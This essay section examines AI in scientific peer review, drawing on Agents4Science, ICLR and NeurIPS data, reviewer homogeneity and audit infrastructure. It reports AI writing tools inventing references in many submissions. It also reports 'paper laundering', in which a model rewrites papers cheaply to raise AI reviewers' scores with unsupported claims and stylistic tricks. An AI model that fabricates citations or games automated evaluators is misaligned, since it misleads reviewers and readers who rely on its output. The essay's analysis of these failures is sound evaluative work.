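### AI does most of the work and people audit it

In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane expects AI's role in reviewing to grow rapidly and thinks it could replace much of the human effort in publishing. The case for this is strongest on measurable tasks where AI has already matched or beaten people, as otto-SR apparently did in screening. People could then check a sample of the output and handle the most difficult cases.

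At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, AI systems were the lead authors of every paper and wrote the first round of reviews. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 each went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 of these papers.

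| AI reviewer | Average score given | Average difference from the human expert's score, in the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The three AI reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had adjusted to match human scores on papers from another conference, but Gemini still gave much higher scores than the other two. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. If Gemini's score was never below the expert's, the experts' average for the 79 papers was at most about 3.3 (6 minus 2.73), even though each paper's AI average was at least 4.0.

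The AI reviewers also caught real mistakes, such as a statistic that one paper gave as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. But the human experts assessed only papers that the AI reviewers had liked. Nobody audited the other 174, so it is unclear how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. If ten of the 174 had deserved a place, experts reading 30 at random would have had an 86% chance of finding at least one.

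The conference also gives reason to doubt that human co-authors will reliably catch an AI's errors. An automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers, or 56%. Some of the flags may have been false, because the check searched the web for each title and flagged any it could not find. But several authors admitted that their AI tools had invented references, and one described a "high proportion" of the references as invented or only loosely relevant.

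Authors may also learn to write in ways that raise their scores from AI reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the source files of 60 conference papers, each with an AI review. The model rewrote each paper for about $0.25, without any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale.

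Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering", because most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding hedges and words like "robust". Some of the larger edits added interpretations that the results did not support. Part of the gain could reflect clearer writing, which is a legitimate reason for authors to use AI. But if AI scores decided which papers a person read, an author near the cut-off could spend 25 cents to improve their chances of being read.

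A conference could use more AI to check the AI reviews. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) objects that this creates a recursive trust problem, because the checking system needs checking too, and the process has to end with human judgement. AI can still be used as a checker, but people have to test the last checker in the chain against cases where they know the answer. There are many such cases for arithmetic and references, but few for originality.

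### Public infrastructure before individual checks

The case for infrastructure is that it could help correct mistakes that no reader could have caught at the time. A doctor could have asked an AI literature tool about vinegar in the summer of 2024, checked every sentence of the answer against the trial and found no mistakes. The journal retracted the trial a year later. A tool that logged which papers each answer used could find every answer based on the trial and notify the people who had received it.

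A log of each AI search would need to record the question, the date, the version of the index and the passages the tool retrieved, in order. It could also list the papers ranked just below the cutoff, which would make omissions much easier to investigate. Independent auditors could run the same questions through several tools and compare which papers each tool missed. Authors and readers would need somewhere to report mistakes, and someone would need to be responsible for correcting them.

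Outsiders can already do some of this checking. MEDLINE records were public, so the Canadian librarians could measure how many human studies a filter discarded without asking the National Library of Medicine for an internal investigation. Agents4Science put its submissions and reviews online, and its *Paper Submissions* page has fields for each paper's AI scores, the extent of AI involvement and an audit of the paper's code. An outsider could therefore still review the 174 papers that no human expert assessed.

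*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) similarly argues that conferences should open important review judgements to scrutiny, challenge and possible correction before giving them full weight in a decision, rather than wait for perfect human or AI evaluators. This is because reviewers have no agreed standard for verifying many of their judgements. AAAI's first phase does not meet this requirement, since authors could not respond to an AI review before a rejection.

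In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a study of conference area chairs, participants strongly agreed that human oversight must remain central. The study recommends tools that let people trace output to its original source. If a tool's summary links to the right page, for example, an area chair needs only a minute to check a claim that a reviewer missed a baseline experiment.

Openness can conflict with security and confidentiality. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts, model versions and other details of their AI systems so that outsiders can audit them, while AAAI keeps its exact prompts secret to make its system harder to game. Secrecy may not help much, because paper laundering needed only an AI review of the paper, which an author can easily obtain. Confidentiality is a better reason to delay disclosure, since a journal can't publish a log that quotes an unpublished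 manuscript. It could still show the log to an auditor, or release it once the manuscript is published.

Messeri and Crockett point out that companies often treat the details of their models as trade secrets, so commercial providers are unlikely to join such a system unless publishers, libraries or funders make it a condition of purchase. The shared parts also need funding. Crossref's purchase of the Retraction Watch database shows that this is possible, but a single purchase doesn't provide continuing support.

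The biggest weakness is that the records help only if people use them. Retraction notices are already public, yet many systematic reviews still rely on retracted trials. Shared databases can also spread their own mistakes, as when OpenAlex wrongly labelled papers as retracted. Infrastructure makes it possible to find and correct mistakes across many tools at once, but people or software must be assigned to look for them.

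### Do people catch AI errors when asked to check?

In the experiment on social science papers, which comes closest to answering this question, teams with ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors than teams without it. But the experiment did not test whether people accepted particular false statements from ChatGPT.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments showing that people trust AI more when a task seems objective, is more difficult or falls outside their own field, and when their workload is heavy. A screener with 5,000 abstracts to read, or a referee checking a method they don't know well, meets several of these conditions. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* cites a more encouraging finding, that people who know more about AI tend to be more sceptical of its recommendations.

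*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. The AI's tendency to give high scores may have influenced the reviewers, but reviewers who use AI could also be more generous themselves, or have less time to find faults.

In ICLR's randomised trial, however, reviewers adopted few of the AI's suggestions, perhaps because they had already formed their own opinions of the papers. Many of the suggestions were about wording, so the low uptake doesn't prove that reviewers could tell good advice from bad.

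Overall, this evidence favours using AI for a second opinion after people have committed to a view. It counts against having people audit finished AI work, unless the auditors first make their own decisions on a sample and then compare them with the AI's. The clerical proposal is safer than a full audit, but it still depends on people noticing when a statistical check is wrong.

A trial at NeurIPS in 2026 should help show how to divide reviewing between people and AI. Baumann and colleagues report that it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and that area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Planting a few false criticisms in the AI's output and counting how many reach the finished reviews would be even more informative. Baumann and colleagues say that whether reviewers catch AI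 errors or pass them on still needs study.

### Does reliance erode the skill that checking needs?

Much of the discussion of whether AI weakens people's skills is argument rather than measurement. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) describes peer review as an exercise in critical introspection and warns that heavy reliance on AI could weaken this capacity. The internet and exam experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite show that people misjudge what they know when they have help, but not that they become less able to do the task without it.

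The risk is probably greatest for beginners. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. An experienced statistician who stops recalculating tables already knows what a suspicious one looks like, but a student who has never recalculated any may not learn to recognise one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* accepts using AI to replicate published results, but calls replication by hand valuable training for early-career researchers.

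The clerical proposal has this problem too, even though it aims to protect human judgement. Checking whether the numbers in a table match the text is tedious, but it makes a new reviewer read the table. If AI takes over all such checks, journals may have to find another way to train the reviewers whose judgement they rely on.

To measure whether relying on AI erodes reviewing skill, researchers could randomly assign new reviewers to work with or without AI for a year, then have both groups review papers containing planted errors. Both groups would need to do this final test without AI, because a good tool could hide a decline in the reviewers' own ability. Until someone runs such a test, the possible loss of skill is a stronger argument against having AI do most of the work than against other arrangements, since the people auditing the AI would get the least practice and need the most skill.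 Journals that choose this arrangement could have their auditors review a few papers from scratch each year to stay in practice, and could compare those reviews with the AI's.

### Can human reviewing keep up with volume?

Conferences have so far coped by recruiting more reviewers. NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) gives 21,575 valid submissions and 20,518 reviewers for that year's main track. If each paper had four reviews, reviewers would have averaged about four reviews each.

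In principle, reviewing capacity can grow with the number of authors, since each new author is a potential reviewer. Verma puts AAAI-26's submissions at nearly 29,000, from 75,000 different authors. Three human reviews for each paper would come to about 87,000, or about 1.2 per author. Many of these authors are students who can't yet review well alone, so the work falls on fewer people. AI also makes it easier for each author to write more papers, which adds reviewing work without adding reviewers. If each author wrote twice as many, the same people would have to write 2.3 reviews each.

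Clerical help won't be enough to handle an increase of that size. Suppose checking references, statistics and formatting takes up 20% of a reviewer's time. If AI did all of it perfectly, reviewers could handle 25% more papers. For reviewers to handle twice as many, AI would have to take over half the work, including some of the judging. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI help reduced reviewers' workload without significantly improving the quality of their reviews. The same quality in less time would be a good result for a conference whose reviewers are overworked.

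The volume of submissions is the best argument for having AI do most of the work. It is not decisive, because journals can also limit submissions or pay reviewers. arXiv and AAAI have begun to limit submissions per author. Domingo argues that the shortage of reviewers results from a business model where authors often pay 3,000 to 5,000 euros to publish and referees receive nothing, so AI would ease the shortage without addressing its cause. Payment might persuade more qualified people to review, though it would not create more experts in a small field.

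Shared infrastructure can modestly reduce reviewers' workload. A shared service could check a paper's references once and pass the results to the next journal when authors resubmit the paper after a rejection. Reviewers could then avoid repeating some checks without giving up any judgement.

### Does wide use of a few models make judgements more alike?

The evidence on this question is better than on the other three. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. When both reviewers were AI systems, 21% of the pairs of criticisms were similar, compared with 3% when both were people. Some of this difference is probably due to the limit of five criticisms per system, which pushed each system towards the most obvious problems, but much of it remains unexplained.

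Baumann and colleagues turned reviews into embeddings and measured how similar they were. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.553 for reviews the researchers generated with Claude and 0.646 for those they generated with GPT-5.1. The AI reviews often repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

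In practice the difference may be smaller. A detector labelled 21% of 75,800 real reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-written. Those reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use different prompts, whereas the test systems used one prompt for every paper. A conference that runs a single official AI reviewer would be more like the test. Embeddings reflect both wording and content, so these figures alone can't show that the AI reviewers missed the same faults.

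Agreement between models may reflect a shared preference rather than the quality of the papers. In the *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulations, several models preferred papers written by AI. Human judges compared 15 pairs of AI-written and human-written papers with especially large differences in the AI scores, and chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The sample is tiny and deliberately extreme, but a conference would not remove a shared preference by averaging the models' scores.

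Extra reviewers add less when they share errors. By a standard formula, n equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The scores of the three AI reviewers at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48. If their errors were equally correlated, the three would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers, and a hundred such reviewers to only about 2.1. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the agreement in their scores must come from real differences between the papers.

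Human reviewers also share biases, especially when they trained in the same places. Baumann and colleagues reply that people's errors are more scattered than those of AI models and partly cancel out, while a rewriting trick that fools one model often works on others. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes a similar view and supports including AI systems that replicate results on review panels, but would leave the final decision to people for now.

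The evidence on uniformity favours using one AI review alongside several human ones over using a panel of AI reviewers with a human auditor. Limiting AI to clerical work, such as checking sums, is safer still, because every reviewer should get the same answer. Outsiders can find a bias shared by several models only by comparing many of their reviews, so infrastructure that makes this possible would help to measure the problem.
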